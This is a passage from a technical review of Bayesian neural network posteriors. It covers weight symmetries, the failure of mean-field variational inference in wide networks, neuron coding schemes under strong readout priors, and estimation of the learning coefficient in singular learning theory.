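| Sign flip: reverse the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights | linear networks and odd activation functions such as tanh | unchanged |
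| Rescaling: multiply a neuron's incoming weights by $c>0$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ | linear and ReLU networks | changes |
| Rotation: rotate a hidden layer's incoming and outgoing weights together | linear networks | unchanged |

The last column assumes one prior variance per layer. The prior density then depends only on each layer's squared norm, and rescaling is the only one of the four that changes this density.

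Permuting a layer's neurons produces separate copies of a solution. A layer of 16 neurons has $16!$ (about $2\times10^{13}$) orderings. Every function that needs 16 different neurons has the same number of copies, so permutations don't favour one such function over another. Rescaling and rotation produce continuous families of solutions, and how the posterior spreads along them is less obvious.

### One linear input again

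Kobialka and colleagues start with the one-input linear network without a width factor, $f(x)=\sum_i a_iw_i\,x$, and suppose that the data fix its slope at $\beta$. The $N$ neurons are interchangeable, so each product $a_iw_i$ must average $\beta/N$. Each weight has mean zero, because flipping both signs in a neuron changes nothing. The covariance between a neuron's two weights is therefore exactly $\beta/N$. In a wide network with prior variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of each weight is approximately

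$$\sigma^2\Bigl(1-\frac1N\Bigr)+\frac{\beta^2}{\sigma^2N^2}.$$

The exact values for $\beta=\sigma=1$ follow from the Bessel-function density of the slope:

| Width $N$ | Variance of each weight | Correlation between a neuron's two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At width 1, a plot of the two weights against each other has a butterfly shape, with one wing for each choice of signs. At width 100, the plot looks almost like the round cloud of the prior.

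The correlation fades at a rate that depends on the output factor. With a factor of $N^{-\gamma}$, the covariance is $\beta N^{\gamma-1}$. It falls like $1/\sqrt N$ under standard scaling but stays constant under mean-field scaling, so wide networks do not always have prior-like weights.

The network with 100 neurons has an average squared norm of about 198, although a squared norm of 2 would be enough to produce the slope. Entropy keeps the posterior far from the minimum-norm solutions.

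### Sharing the work of a ReLU neuron

Suppose a small ReLU network fits the data with the smallest possible weights, and let $\omega$ be the vector of incoming and outgoing weights of one of its neurons. A wider network can replace this neuron with $k$ copies with weights $\sqrt{c_1}\,\omega,\dots,\sqrt{c_k}\,\omega$, where the shares $c_j$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Since the incoming and outgoing weights of copy $j$ are each scaled by $\sqrt{c_j}$, it contributes a fraction $c_j$ of the original output. The squared norms of the copies also add up to that of the original neuron. Every choice of shares therefore gives the same function and prior density.

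Only volume distinguishes the choices. The amplitudes $\sqrt{c_j}$ lie on a sphere, and a uniform distribution on this sphere gives the shares a density proportional to $\prod_jc_j^{-1/2}$. Kobialka and colleagues then also count the weight settings close to these exact solutions. A copy with a longer weight vector has more room to deviate in the $d$ directions perpendicular to it, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and they take this room to be proportional to $c_j^{d/2}$. The density becomes

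$$p(c_1,\dots,c_k)\propto\prod_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{\frac{d+1}{2}-1},$$

a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter $(d+1)/2$. As Kobialka and colleagues point out, more inputs make the shares more equal. With two copies, the standard deviation of a share is 0.29 for one input, 0.19 for five and 0.05 for 99.

The step from a parameter of $1/2$ to $(d+1)/2$ depends on how closeness is defined. It is correct if each copy can deviate by the same angle, but the paper's formal definition uses the same distance for every copy, which would leave the parameter at $1/2$. Sampling is therefore better evidence here than the proof.

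In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) tested this prediction on data from a ReLU network with five inputs and five hidden neurons, fitting networks with up to 40 hidden neurons. Rügamer matched each sampled neuron to the true neuron with the most similar incoming weights. In groups of 2 to 14 copies, the shares closely followed the predicted distribution, whose parameter is 3 for five inputs. The average amplitudes also agreed with the theory, which gives 0.69 for two copies, whereas a parameter of $1/2$ would give 0.64. The average shares agreed too, but for $k$ copies these are $1/k$ under any symmetric distribution.

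Both papers describe weights near the minimum-norm solutions, but a posterior with a fixed prior variance need not concentrate there. For example, a single linear neuron with slope 1 has an average squared weight of 1.43, compared with the minimum-norm value of 1. More data would not reduce this average, because the data do not constrain the ratio of the neuron's two weights. Rügamer still expects the posterior to contract to the minimum-norm weights as the amount of data grows, and reports that the variance within one ordering of the neurons vanished in networks of exactly the right width. A vanishing variance would require either a very small prior variance or chains that hardly move along the rescaling directions. The second is possible because each chain started from an optimised network.

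### A balance law for the layers

For ReLU networks without biases, Kobialka and colleagues also have an exact result that does not require the weights to be near a minimum-norm solution. Let $W_l$ be the weights of layer $l$, $n_l$ their number and $\sigma_l^2$ their prior variance. Integrating by parts over these weights gives

$$\bigl\langle W_l\cdot\nabla_{W_l}E\bigr\rangle+\frac{\langle\|W_l\|^2\rangle}{\sigma_l^2}=n_l,$$

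where the averages are over the posterior. The first term is the rate at which the energy changes when all the weights of layer $l$ grow in proportion. Multiplying any one layer by $c$ multiplies the network's output by $c$, whichever layer it is, so this term is the same for every layer. Subtracting the equations for two adjacent layers leaves

$$\frac{\langle\|W_l\|^2\rangle}{\sigma_l^2}-n_l=\frac{\langle\|W_{l+1}\|^2\rangle}{\sigma_{l+1}^2}-n_{l+1}.$$

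Each side is zero under the prior. Under the posterior, half of each side is the amount by which the data raise that layer's average weight penalty, so the data change the average penalty of every layer by the same number of nats, whatever the layer's size or prior variance.

The same increase in a layer's total weight penalty raises the average squared weight more in a small layer, because fewer weights share the increase. For example, a network with five inputs, several hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output has 80 weights in the first layer, 256 between each pair of hidden layers and 16 in the last layer. If the data raise the weight penalty by 10 nats per layer, the average squared weight rises by 25% in the first layer, 8% in the middle layers and 125% in the last.

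The same argument applies to a single neuron and relates its incoming weights to its outgoing ones. The law describes averages over the posterior, so an individual sampled network can be unbalanced. Biases and activation functions such as tanh break the equality between layers.

### Directions the data leave free

A local approximation explains why many combinations of weights keep their prior variance. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the $P$ training outputs with respect to all $D$ weights, at a network that fits well. If the outputs are nearly linear in the weights around this point, the posterior there is roughly Gaussian, with inverse covariance

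$$\frac{J^\top J}{\kappa}+\frac{I}{\sigma^2}.$$

Moving the weights in a direction $v$ with $Jv=0$ leaves the training outputs unchanged to first order. The data term is then zero, so the variance in that direction is $\sigma^2$, the same as under the prior. If instead $v$ is a unit eigenvector of $J^\top J$ and a unit step along it moves the output vector a distance of 3, the variance falls to 0.1 when $\sigma=\kappa=1$.

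Since $J$ has only $P$ rows, at least $D-P$ independent directions are free. Bias-free ReLU networks have free directions even when there are more examples than weights, because every active hidden neuron has a rescaling direction. Kobialka and colleagues sampled a ReLU network with two hidden neurons on linear data, split the samples into components along free and constrained directions, and found that the free components agreed with the prior.

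The approximation can be poor for a neuron that contributes a lot to the output. For a single linear neuron with $w_1w_2=1$ and $\sigma=1$, it gives a variance of 1 in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other. The exact value is 0.43, because the equivalent settings lie on a curve and the weight penalty rises faster along this curve than along the straight line used in the approximation. When many neurons each contribute a little, as in the linear network of width 100, the prior's variance is much more accurate.

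### Sampling with thousands of chains

Kobialka and colleagues ran unusually large sampling experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons. They drew 10 million samples from 10,000 independent chains on the airfoil dataset (regression, 1,503 examples) and 8 million from 8,000 chains on the ionosphere dataset (classification, 351 examples).

Weights in the middle layers had distributions close to their Gaussian priors, while those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were tightly concentrated. Kobialka and colleagues attribute the difference to biases, which break the rescaling symmetry where signals enter and leave the network. Layer size may also contribute, since the balance law predicts larger changes per weight in small layers. In a much smaller network trained on the airfoil data, the symmetries produced sharp, separate patterns in the weight distributions.

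They also looked for redundancy directly in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For each sampled network, they grouped neurons with similar activations on the training data and searched for a way to shift outgoing weight between neurons in the same group without changing the output. Such flat directions became more common as the networks grew, and appeared in nearly every sample of the larger networks.

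To see how many chains are useful, Kobialka and colleagues measured the log predictive density, the logarithm of the average probability density that the sampled networks assign to held-out labels. It largely levelled off after 10 to 20 chains, although it still rose slowly up to 10,000 chains. Rügamer found that a chain is unlikely to switch orderings even once, so 10 to 20 chains can visit only a tiny fraction of the $16!$ orderings of even one layer. But reordered networks make identical predictions, so the sampler doesn't have to visit them all. The levelling off is evidence that the chains cover most of the functions they can reach, but it can't rule out a region that all of them miss.

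Sampling still predicted better than repeated optimisation on the ionosphere data. A single chain had a log predictive density of −0.154 and an accuracy of 94.4%, compared with −0.292 and 91.5% for an ensemble of 8,000 separately optimised networks.

### Prior-like weights do not mean ignored data

The data can determine a combination of weights even when each weight still looks like a draw from the prior. Suppose 1,000 weights have independent standard Gaussian priors and the data fix their sum exactly. Each weight's variance falls only from 1 to 0.999, and the correlation between any two weights is about −0.001, so a plot of one weight, or of any pair, would look like the prior.

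The airfoil samples are consistent with this. Kobialka and colleagues computed the covariances between all the weights in networks of two sizes, both of which predicted well, and found intricate patterns of correlation in each.

Pooling the chains can hide even strong specialisation, because the distribution of one neuron's weights over all orderings of the neurons is an average over the whole layer. In the parity network, the 9 specialised neurons would make up less than 2% of that average.

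### Why independent weights fail

Mean-field variational inference cannot represent these correlations because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose the data narrow the sum of the 1,000 weights to a tenth of its prior standard deviation without shifting it. The exact posterior narrows in only one direction in weight space, and its relative entropy is 1.81 nats. Independent weights can match the variance of the sum only if each narrows by the same factor, which brings the total relative entropy to 1,808 nats.

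In *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) compare a mean-field approximation with a mixture that also includes all its equivalent versions, such as those with the same sum of weights. The two fit the data equally well, but the mean-field approximation has the higher relative entropy, and they call this difference the invariance gap. The gap disappears if the approximation equals the prior, so minimising the free energy pulls mean-field solutions towards the prior. They show that in overparameterised linear regression, optimising the mixture instead recovers the exact posterior.

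Treating the weights of a neural network as independent distorts the average prediction as well as the variance, because independent weights can change the average prediction only by moving their own averages. In the one-input linear network with standard scaling and unit prior variances, an average output of $u$ then requires a relative entropy of at least $\sqrt N\,|u|$, the full minimum-norm penalty. For $u=1$ and 10,000 neurons, that is 100 nats, compared with half a nat for the exact posterior.

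*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* proves that the mean-field approximation fails at any depth if the activation function is odd and has a bounded slope. With one hidden layer, the average output can differ from the prior's by at most a constant times the relative entropy divided by $\sqrt N$. The width-independent limit on the exact posterior's relative entropy also applies to the best mean-field approximation, so its average output converges to the prior's as the network widens. A similar bound covers the variance. Because the mean and variance both match the prior's in the limit, the approximation fits the data no better than the prior, and its optimal relative entropy goes to zero.

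The paper's bounds are too loose to predict the width at which a practical network fails, but in experiments with two training points labelled −1 and 1, networks with more than 1,000 neurons already had average predictions within about 0.01 of the prior's.

ReLU is not an odd function, and its average activation under the prior is positive. Raising the mean of every readout weight by $1/\sqrt N$ therefore changes the average output by a fixed amount, while the total relative entropy is only half a nat. This allows a wide mean-field ReLU network to learn a target shaped like its average activation, and the paper constructs a dataset where this happens. Results on the other datasets were less clear, but ReLU networks tended to fit worse as they got wider.

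Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that the approximation also collapses to the prior for ReLU if the readout has a factor of $1/N$. This result is less informative about the independence assumption, because with that factor, and with the dataset and noise variance fixed, even the exact posterior's predictions return to the prior's. Huix and colleagues restore the balance between data fit and the prior by tempering the likelihood, with a temperature proportional to $P/N$.

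Kobialka and colleagues tested a small residual network of about 76,000 weights on CIFAR-10. Mean-field variational inference reached 71.3% accuracy, and an ensemble of ten sampling chains reached 82.7%. Ten separately optimised networks, with no posterior sampling, reached 82.2%, so keeping correlations between weights does not explain all of the difference.

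## What individual neurons learn under a strong prior

When the readout has a very strong prior, how neurons divide up a task depends on their activation function. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Van Meegen and Sompolinsky derived the posterior of single neurons in this setting and compared it with sampled networks. They call the set of classes that activate a neuron its code. In linear networks, every neuron responds to every class in varying degrees. In sigmoidal networks, large groups of neurons share a few codes. In ReLU networks, a few very active neurons encode the task, and the task barely affects the rest.

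### A readout prior that depends on the dataset

The network has one output for each class $r$,

$$f_r(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i^r\,\phi(z_i(x)),$$

where the preactivation $z_i(x)$ is neuron $i$'s weighted input sum. This is mean-field scaling, again with noise variance $\kappa=\kappa_0/N$. (Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call $\kappa_0$ the temperature.) The new ingredient is the readout's prior variance, which falls like $1/P$ in networks with one hidden layer. Width, dataset and input dimension grow in proportion, and the theory describes the limit of small $\kappa_0$, where the network fits every label.

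If the prior variance did not fall, the readout weights would grow and undo part of the factor $1/N$. A linear network with one hidden layer and one output shows by how much. Let $U$ be the posterior average of the squared readout weight and $K_0$ the matrix of input similarities $x_\mu\cdot x_\nu/d$. With unit prior variance on the hidden weights, Li and Sompolinsky's equation for $Q=U/\sigma_a^2$ becomes

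$$U^2=(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_a^2\,U+\sigma_a^2\,y^\top K_0^{-1}y.$$

The last term grows in proportion to $P$, so for a fixed $\sigma_a$ the average squared readout weight grows like $\sqrt P$. The similarity matrix of the hidden activations is $K_0+yy^\top/U$, so larger readout weights mean weaker features. The table is for a network with 500 neurons, 500 examples with mutually orthogonal inputs, and labels of $\pm1$.

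| | Average squared readout weight | Learned similarity of two examples in the same class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scaling, $\sigma_a^2=1$ | 1 | 0.002 |
| Mean-field scaling, $\sigma_a^2=1$ | 22 | 0.045 |
| Mean-field scaling, $\sigma_a^2=1/500$ | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, a typical readout weight is about 22 prior standard deviations from zero, and its weight penalty is about 250 nats. This penalty grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

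### What freezes and what keeps fluctuating

With one hidden layer, one output and orthogonal inputs, the posterior of a single readout weight is

$$p(a)\propto e^{-P\,G(a)},\qquad G(a)=\frac{a^2}{2}-\frac1P\sum_{\mu}\log\bigl\langle e^{\,a\,t_\mu\phi(\xi)}\bigr\rangle_\xi,\qquad t_\mu=\frac{y_\mu-f(x_\mu)}{\kappa_0},$$

where $\xi$ is a standard Gaussian, the prior distribution of a preactivation. This is the earlier mean-field distribution of one neuron, averaged over its hidden weights. The first term of $G$ is the readout's weight cost. The second is the gain from activations that match the remaining errors, after subtracting what the hidden weights lose in weight cost and entropy. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call $G$ an energy, although it contains all three ingredients of the free energy.

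$G$ does not grow with the dataset, but the exponent multiplies it by $P$. With 500 examples, a readout value whose $G$ is 0.02 above the minimum is about 22,000 times less probable than one at the minimum. The readout weights therefore settle on the minima of $G$, unless $G$ is nearly flat.

The preactivation $z$ on one training example has no such factor. Given $a$, its density is proportional to $\exp(-z^2/2+a\,t_\mu\phi(z))$ and stays broad however many examples there are.

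Suppose $\phi$ is a sigmoid rising from 0 to 1, and half the labels are $+1$ and half $-1$. Solving the equations numerically gives two minima, at $a\approx\pm2.27$, with half the neurons in each. Neurons with a positive readout weight have an average activation of 0.94 on the positive class and 0.06 on the negative class, and these values are swapped for neurons with a negative weight. The output on a positive example is then $\tfrac12\cdot2.27\cdot(0.94-0.06)\approx1$, as required.

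The readout weights in each group have a standard deviation of about 0.05 with 500 examples, and it would be 0.005 with 50,000. The preactivation on an example of the neuron's own class has a standard deviation of 0.57 in both cases, more than half its prior value. So as the number of examples grows, the readout weights become nearly fixed, as does the neuron's code, while the hidden layer keeps much of its entropy.

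To change groups, a neuron would have to pass through $a=0$, where its probability density is lower by a factor of about $e^{600}$. The full posterior is symmetric under reordering of the neurons, so it gives equal probability to all of the roughly $10^{149}$ ways to split 500 neurons into two equal groups, but a single sampler run practically never moves from one split to another. Physicists call this spontaneous breaking of the permutation symmetry.

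In this example the two minima are equally deep by symmetry. In general, codes can coexist only if their values of $G$ agree to within about $1/P$. They can agree this closely because the neurons influence one another. If too many neurons adopted one code, the errors would shift to favour the others. The errors similarly keep two minima balanced in the mixed phase of the modular-addition network.

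### Linear networks: graded responses

For a linear neuron, the average in $G$ is a Gaussian integral, and

$$G(a)=\frac{a^2}{2}\Bigl(1-\frac1P\sum_\mu t_\mu^2\Bigr).$$

The gain and the weight penalty are both quadratic in $a$, and at the solution they cancel almost exactly, leaving $P\,G(a)=a^2/2U$. This no longer has a factor of $P$, so the readout weights keep a Gaussian distribution with variance $U$ and never freeze.

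A neuron's average activation on the training examples is $a\,y/U$, the label pattern multiplied by a strength that varies from neuron to neuron. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this an analog code. They sampled networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on a toy task with 200 orthogonal inputs and three classes, assigned at random in the proportions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The readout weights ranged over the whole Gaussian during sampling. The class structure was clear in the second hidden layer but hardly visible in the first, where the theory predicts a learned component weaker by a factor of order $1/\sqrt P$.

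### Sigmoidal networks: a few shared codes

A sigmoidal activation cannot exceed 1, so a neuron near that limit can double its contribution only by doubling its readout weight, which quadruples the penalty on that weight. Many neurons with moderate readout weights therefore incur a smaller total penalty than a few with large ones.

In the sigmoidal version of the toy task, with 500 neurons and 500 examples, the codes depended on the target value for the wrong classes, while the target for the correct class was always 1. A denotes the large class, and B and C denote the two small ones.

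| Target for wrong classes | Codes present |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B, C, AB, AC, BC |
| 0.3 | A, AB, AC, BC |
| 0.4 | AB, AC, BC |
| 0.5 | AB, AC, BC, ABC |

Relabelling the task is thus enough to change what individual neurons respond to, even if every example stays in the same class. At a target of 0.5, the equations also have solutions with only three codes. Their free energy is higher than that of the four-code solutions by an amount proportional to the width, so four codes are more probable under the posterior, even though three would be enough to solve the task.

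Enough noise removes the codes. With the target at 0.5, there was no code at $\kappa_0=0.1$ or $0.08$, and the distribution of readout weights had a single peak. At $\kappa_0=0.07$, some neurons had codes, and at $\kappa_0=0.01$ the pattern was the same as at $\kappa_0=0.0001$.

In a network with two hidden layers, the codes in the last hidden layer stayed fixed during sampling because the readout weights were frozen. First-layer neurons had no comparable constraint and exchanged codes with one another, but once the neurons were reordered, the layer looked the same at the end of the run as at the beginning.

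### ReLU networks: a few outliers

Splitting a ReLU neuron into smaller copies leaves the weight cost unchanged, so something else must determine how many neurons produce the output.

The quantity $G$ arises because a neuron that responds to one class must be silent on the others, which requires a negative preactivation on each of their examples. With orthogonal inputs, this has prior probability 1/2 per example, so silence on 250 examples reduces the log prior mass by $250\log2\approx173$ nats, whether the neuron is weak or strong. Using a hundred weak neurons for a class instead of one strong neuron would incur this reduction a hundred times. Entropy favoured sharing the output among neurons in the one-input linear network, where no neuron had to be silent.

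On the toy task with 500 ReLU neurons, the sampled posterior had three outlier neurons, one for each class. Their activations and readout weights were of order $\sqrt N$, so each neuron's contribution to the output remained of order one despite the factor $1/N$. The other 497 neurons shared one small vector of readout weights and were largely task-agnostic. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, three outliers appeared in each layer, and the same neurons remained outliers throughout sampling.

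The difference between saturating and non-saturating neurons is not unique to the very strong prior, because it also appears under standard scaling. With that scaling, a small group of ReLU neurons specialised in the parity networks, and a growing number of erf neurons specialised on Rubin and colleagues' cubic target.

### Handwritten digits and photographs

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky then used images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For the MNIST tests, they used the digits 0, 1 and 2 and measured the squared error on 1,000 test images.

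| Network | Training images | Codes on test images | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two layers of 100 | 100 digits | graded, as in training | lower error than the Gaussian process |
| Sigmoidal, one layer of 100 | 100 digits | mostly as in training | lower error than the Gaussian process |
| ReLU, one layer of 100 | 100 digits | three outliers, as in training | lower error than the Gaussian process |
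| Sigmoidal, one layer of 100 | 100 grey CIFAR-10 photographs, three classes | lost | nearly random predictions |
| Sigmoidal, two layers of 1,000 | all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | partly kept | 45% accuracy over ten classes |

The network in the fourth row had the same clear codes on the training images as the digit network, but it had learned almost nothing that carried over to new photographs. Clear codes on the training set are therefore no evidence of generalisation. The same is true in the toy task, where the labels are random and there is nothing to generalise.

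### Strong features, same average prediction

In the linear network, the learned features leave the average prediction exactly where a Gaussian process would put it. Let $f(x)=k_0(x)^\top K_0^{-1}y$ be the Gaussian-process prediction without label noise. The learned kernel between any two inputs is

$$K(x,x')=K_0(x,x')+\frac{f(x)\,f(x')}{U}.$$

The new part of the kernel depends on the inputs only through the old kernel's predictions for them. For the average prediction, such a change is equivalent to rescaling the old kernel, as *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) also finds for this kind of network. Without label noise, the rescaling has no effect on the average prediction.

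The variance does differ. For one hidden layer it is

$$\frac UN\bigl(K_0(x,x)-k_0(x)^\top K_0^{-1}k_0(x)\bigr),$$

whereas the Gaussian process used for comparison has 1 in place of $U/N$. The digit tests measure the error of single sampled networks, which includes this variance, and that explains the linear network's lower error.

The formula suggests that the lower variance, which Van Meegen and Sompolinsky count as a benefit of feature learning, comes from the smaller output scale. Without label noise, shrinking the prior variance of a Gaussian process also lowers the variance of its predictions and leaves their average unchanged. A Gaussian process with the same prior as the linear network would have $\sigma_a^2/N$ in place of $U/N$. In the example with 500 neurons and 500 examples, $\sigma_a^2/N$ is 500 times smaller than $U/N$, so learning the features raises the variance compared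 with a fixed kernel under the same prior.

For the nonlinear networks, too, most of the improvement on the digits came from lower variance, although the sigmoidal network's average prediction was slightly better than the Gaussian process's. A task with a hundred images of three easily distinguished digits leaves little room for better features to improve predictions. Lauditi and colleagues reported an advantage for adaptive kernels at large sample sizes, and learned features greatly reduced the number of examples needed for the cubic target. The exact result holds for linear networks, and we can infer little from it about how much a nonlinear network can gain.

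### Another transition under mean-field scaling

Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, use the same scaling of the readout and the noise, but do not shrink the readout's prior variance as the dataset grows. They compare ordinary deep networks with recurrent ones, which apply the same hidden weights at every step. When the labels are weak relative to the prior variances, both kinds learn features and have identical kernels. Above a critical label strength, the recurrent network's activations at different steps align and an outlying eigenvalue appears in its hidden weight matrix, while the deep network has no such transition.

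For linear networks, the controlling quantity is the squared label size divided by the product of the prior variances along the path from input to output. Strengthening the prior on any layer can therefore push a recurrent network across the threshold. Mean-field scaling alone does not determine the state of the hidden layers, because changing the remaining constants can produce a qualitatively different one.

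### Why ordinary training seldom shows these codes

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky consider two ways in which ordinary training differs from this posterior. It does not run for a very long time with added Gaussian noise, and it does not adjust the regularisation to the size of the dataset. To test the effect of the noise, they ran gradient descent without it on the toy task, with 100 neurons and 100 examples. Sigmoidal networks reached the same codes, apart from a few deviating neurons in some runs. ReLU networks also developed codes, but these were less sparse than with noise from every starting point, probably because the networks got stuck in local minima.

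Codes appeared without noise, so van Meegen and Sompolinsky conclude that the regularisation seems crucial. They set the weight-decay coefficient on the readout to $P$ times the one on the hidden weights, and they know of no common practice like this.

However, their noiseless runs also started from weights drawn from the strong prior, so the initial outputs were tiny. The experiments therefore do not separate the effect of a strong prior from that of small initial weights, which have a similar effect by themselves. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, describe how neurons in a layer gather into groups with similar outputs during training, especially from a small initialisation. When they fitted a tanh curve with 1,000 tanh neurons, the incoming weights converged on one pair of opposite directions, and they clustered more tightly when the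 initial weights were smaller. The usual initialisation schemes in software such as PyTorch instead give the weights a standard deviation proportional to the inverse square root of the layer size.

Related structure appears in ordinary networks. Xu and colleagues found grouped neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, but much less grouping in its first layer. Many trained classifiers also show neural collapse, in which the last-layer activations for all training examples of a class converge to one point and the class averages spread out at equal angles. The average activations in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's sigmoidal and ReLU networks also have this geometry, but individual activations still fluctuate around those averages.

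Common measurements can also miss a code. The kernel can be the same whether a class activates one neuron strongly or half of the layer moderately. Rotating all the activations together preserves both the kernel and neural collapse but mixes the neurons and hides the code, so finding a code requires looking at the neurons individually.

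## Estimating the entropy of trained networks

For a linear network with one input, a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate the prior mass of the weights that produce each output. Nobody can calculate this mass exactly for an ordinary trained network, so researchers estimate it from a large-sample formula or by sampling. The estimates are also relevant to a dispute about why ordinary training works. If most of the weight settings that fit the data also generalise, gradient descent might work well simply because it tends to end up in the largest region of settings that fit.

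### Free energy in large samples

Let $L_0$ be the lowest expected loss per example (negative log-likelihood) that a network can reach, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior mass of the weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of it. In singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe founded, this mass shrinks like a power of $\varepsilon$:

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

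The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. (It has nothing to do with weight decay, which used the same letter earlier.) With $P$ examples, weights more than about $1/P$ above the minimum have at least one extra nat of energy, so the likelihood largely rules them out. The evidence is then roughly $e^{-PL_0}\,V(1/P)$, and

$$-\log Z\approx PL_0+\lambda\log P-\log c.$$

Papers on the theory write $n$ for $P$, and Plummer includes a further term in $\log\log P$, which grows much more slowly.

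If moving the weights in any direction raises the loss quadratically, $V$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{D/2}$, where $D$ is the number of weights, and $\lambda$ is $D/2$. Redundant weights lower $\lambda$. A linear network with one input and 100 neurons has 200 weights, but the data determine only its slope, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 100.

The formula also describes how the posterior divides between regions. Suppose two regions have the same loss, with $\lambda=10$ in one and $\lambda=12$ in the other. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 100. But *any* difference in loss eventually matters more, because its effect on the log odds grows in proportion to $P$. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* notes that the theorem that low-$\lambda$ points dominate the posterior concerns the limit of infinite data.

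### The prior variance in the constant term

Changing the prior variance changes $c$ but not $\lambda$, as long as the prior density is positive and finite near the best weights. At a fixed width, the effect of this change on the free energy therefore stays constant as the dataset grows.

That constant can be much larger than the logarithmic term. In the linear network with 100 neurons, mean-field scaling and a slope of 1, reducing $s$, the product of the two prior standard deviations, from 1 to 0.1 raises the free energy by nearly 800 nats. With a million examples, $\lambda\log P$ is only about 7 nats. It would equal that increase only when $\log P$ reached about 1,600.

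If the width grows with the data, or the prior variance shrinks with the width, the "constant" varies. Reduced entropy suits these cases better because it measures prior mass at a fixed accuracy.

### Measuring λ around a trained network

Suppose every example counts $\beta$ times in the likelihood, and let $Z_\beta$ be the resulting evidence. Plummer shows that the derivative of $-\log Z_\beta$ with respect to $\beta$ is the average energy of networks sampled at that $\beta$. In the large-sample formula, $\beta P$ takes the place of $P$, and the derivative is $PL_0+\lambda/\beta$. This suggests the estimate

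$$\hat\lambda=\beta P\,\bigl(\langle\ell\rangle_\beta-\ell(w^*)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss per example and $w^*$ is the trained network's weights. A common choice is $\beta=1/\log P$. With 10,000 examples, for instance, $\beta$ is about 0.11, and if the sampled networks have an average loss 0.01 above that of the trained one, $\hat\lambda$ is about 11.

Langevin sampling estimates the average. Without a constraint, the sampler might drift to a different solution, so the usual procedure adds a penalty $\tfrac g2\|w-w^*\|^2$ that keeps it near the trained weights $w^*$. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call this kind of term ad hoc and note that the sampler needs many passes through the data to converge.

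The penalty acts as a Gaussian prior centred on $w^*$ and replaces the network's own prior. It also affects the answer at finite $P$. If the loss has curvature $h$ in some direction, that direction contributes

$$\frac12\,\frac{\beta Ph}{\beta Ph+g}$$

to $\hat\lambda$. With $\beta P=1{,}000$ and $g=1$, a direction of curvature 1 adds almost exactly 1/2, one of curvature 0.001 adds 1/4, and one of curvature 0.000001 adds practically nothing. An ordinary Gaussian prior centred on $w^*$ would have the same effect, with $g=1/\sigma^2$. So the limiting $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the prior variance, but an estimate from a finite dataset can.

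### A network that learns zero

Vaintrob's essay *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (2026) argues that the limiting value of $\lambda$ says little about learning at realistic amounts of data. ("SLT" is singular learning theory.) The example is a network with 128 tanh neurons, no biases and one Gaussian input,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{128}a_i\tanh(w_ix),$$

which has to output zero everywhere. If every readout weight $a_i$ is zero, the 128 incoming weights can take any value. That leaves 128 constrained directions, each contributing 1/2, and Vaintrob concludes that $\lambda=64$.

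To see what happens with less data, Vaintrob writes the output as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients, which for tanh shrink very fast with degree. With $P$ examples, a polynomial whose squared coefficient is far below $1/P$ has no noticeable effect on the energy. The number of polynomials that matter grows only like $(\log P)^2$, and the measured $\hat\lambda$ can be at most half that number. Reaching 64 would therefore take a very large dataset, roughly exponential in the size of the network.

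Vaintrob's sampling experiment agreed with this picture, with $\hat\lambda$ growing roughly like $(\log P)^2$. This makes the free energy grow like $(\log P)^3$ instead of $\log P$, though the essay cautions that sampling at such low temperatures is unreliable.

The figure of 64 is wrong, though, because the network has a much larger set of near-solutions. Suppose all the incoming weights are smaller than $\varepsilon^{1/6}$, which has a prior mass of order $\varepsilon^{128/6}$. Since $\tanh z\approx z-z^3/3$, the output is $x\sum_ia_iw_i$ plus a remainder of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, and this remainder adds only order $\varepsilon$ to the squared error. The sum $\sum_ia_iw_i$ is typically of order $\varepsilon^{1/6}$ and has to be of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, which brings in another factor of $\varepsilon^{1/3}$. So $V(\varepsilon)$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^{21.7}$, and $\lambda$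 cannot exceed 21.7. Using $j$ terms of the series instead of one gives the bound

$$\lambda\le\frac{128+j^2+j}{4j+2},$$

which is lowest at $j=11$, where it is about 5.65.

The true limit is therefore below 6, and $\hat\lambda$ should never settle near 64, so the astronomical numbers of examples needed to reach 64 matter much less. If $\hat\lambda$ grows like $(\log P)^2$, it reaches 5.65 at about 30% of the value of $\log P$ at which it would reach 64. If reaching 64 took $10^{30}$ examples, reaching 5.65 would take about $10^9$. A weaker point still holds, that until the data can resolve about eleven polynomials, $\hat\lambda$ depends on how many they resolve and not on the limiting exponent.

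### Approximate singularities

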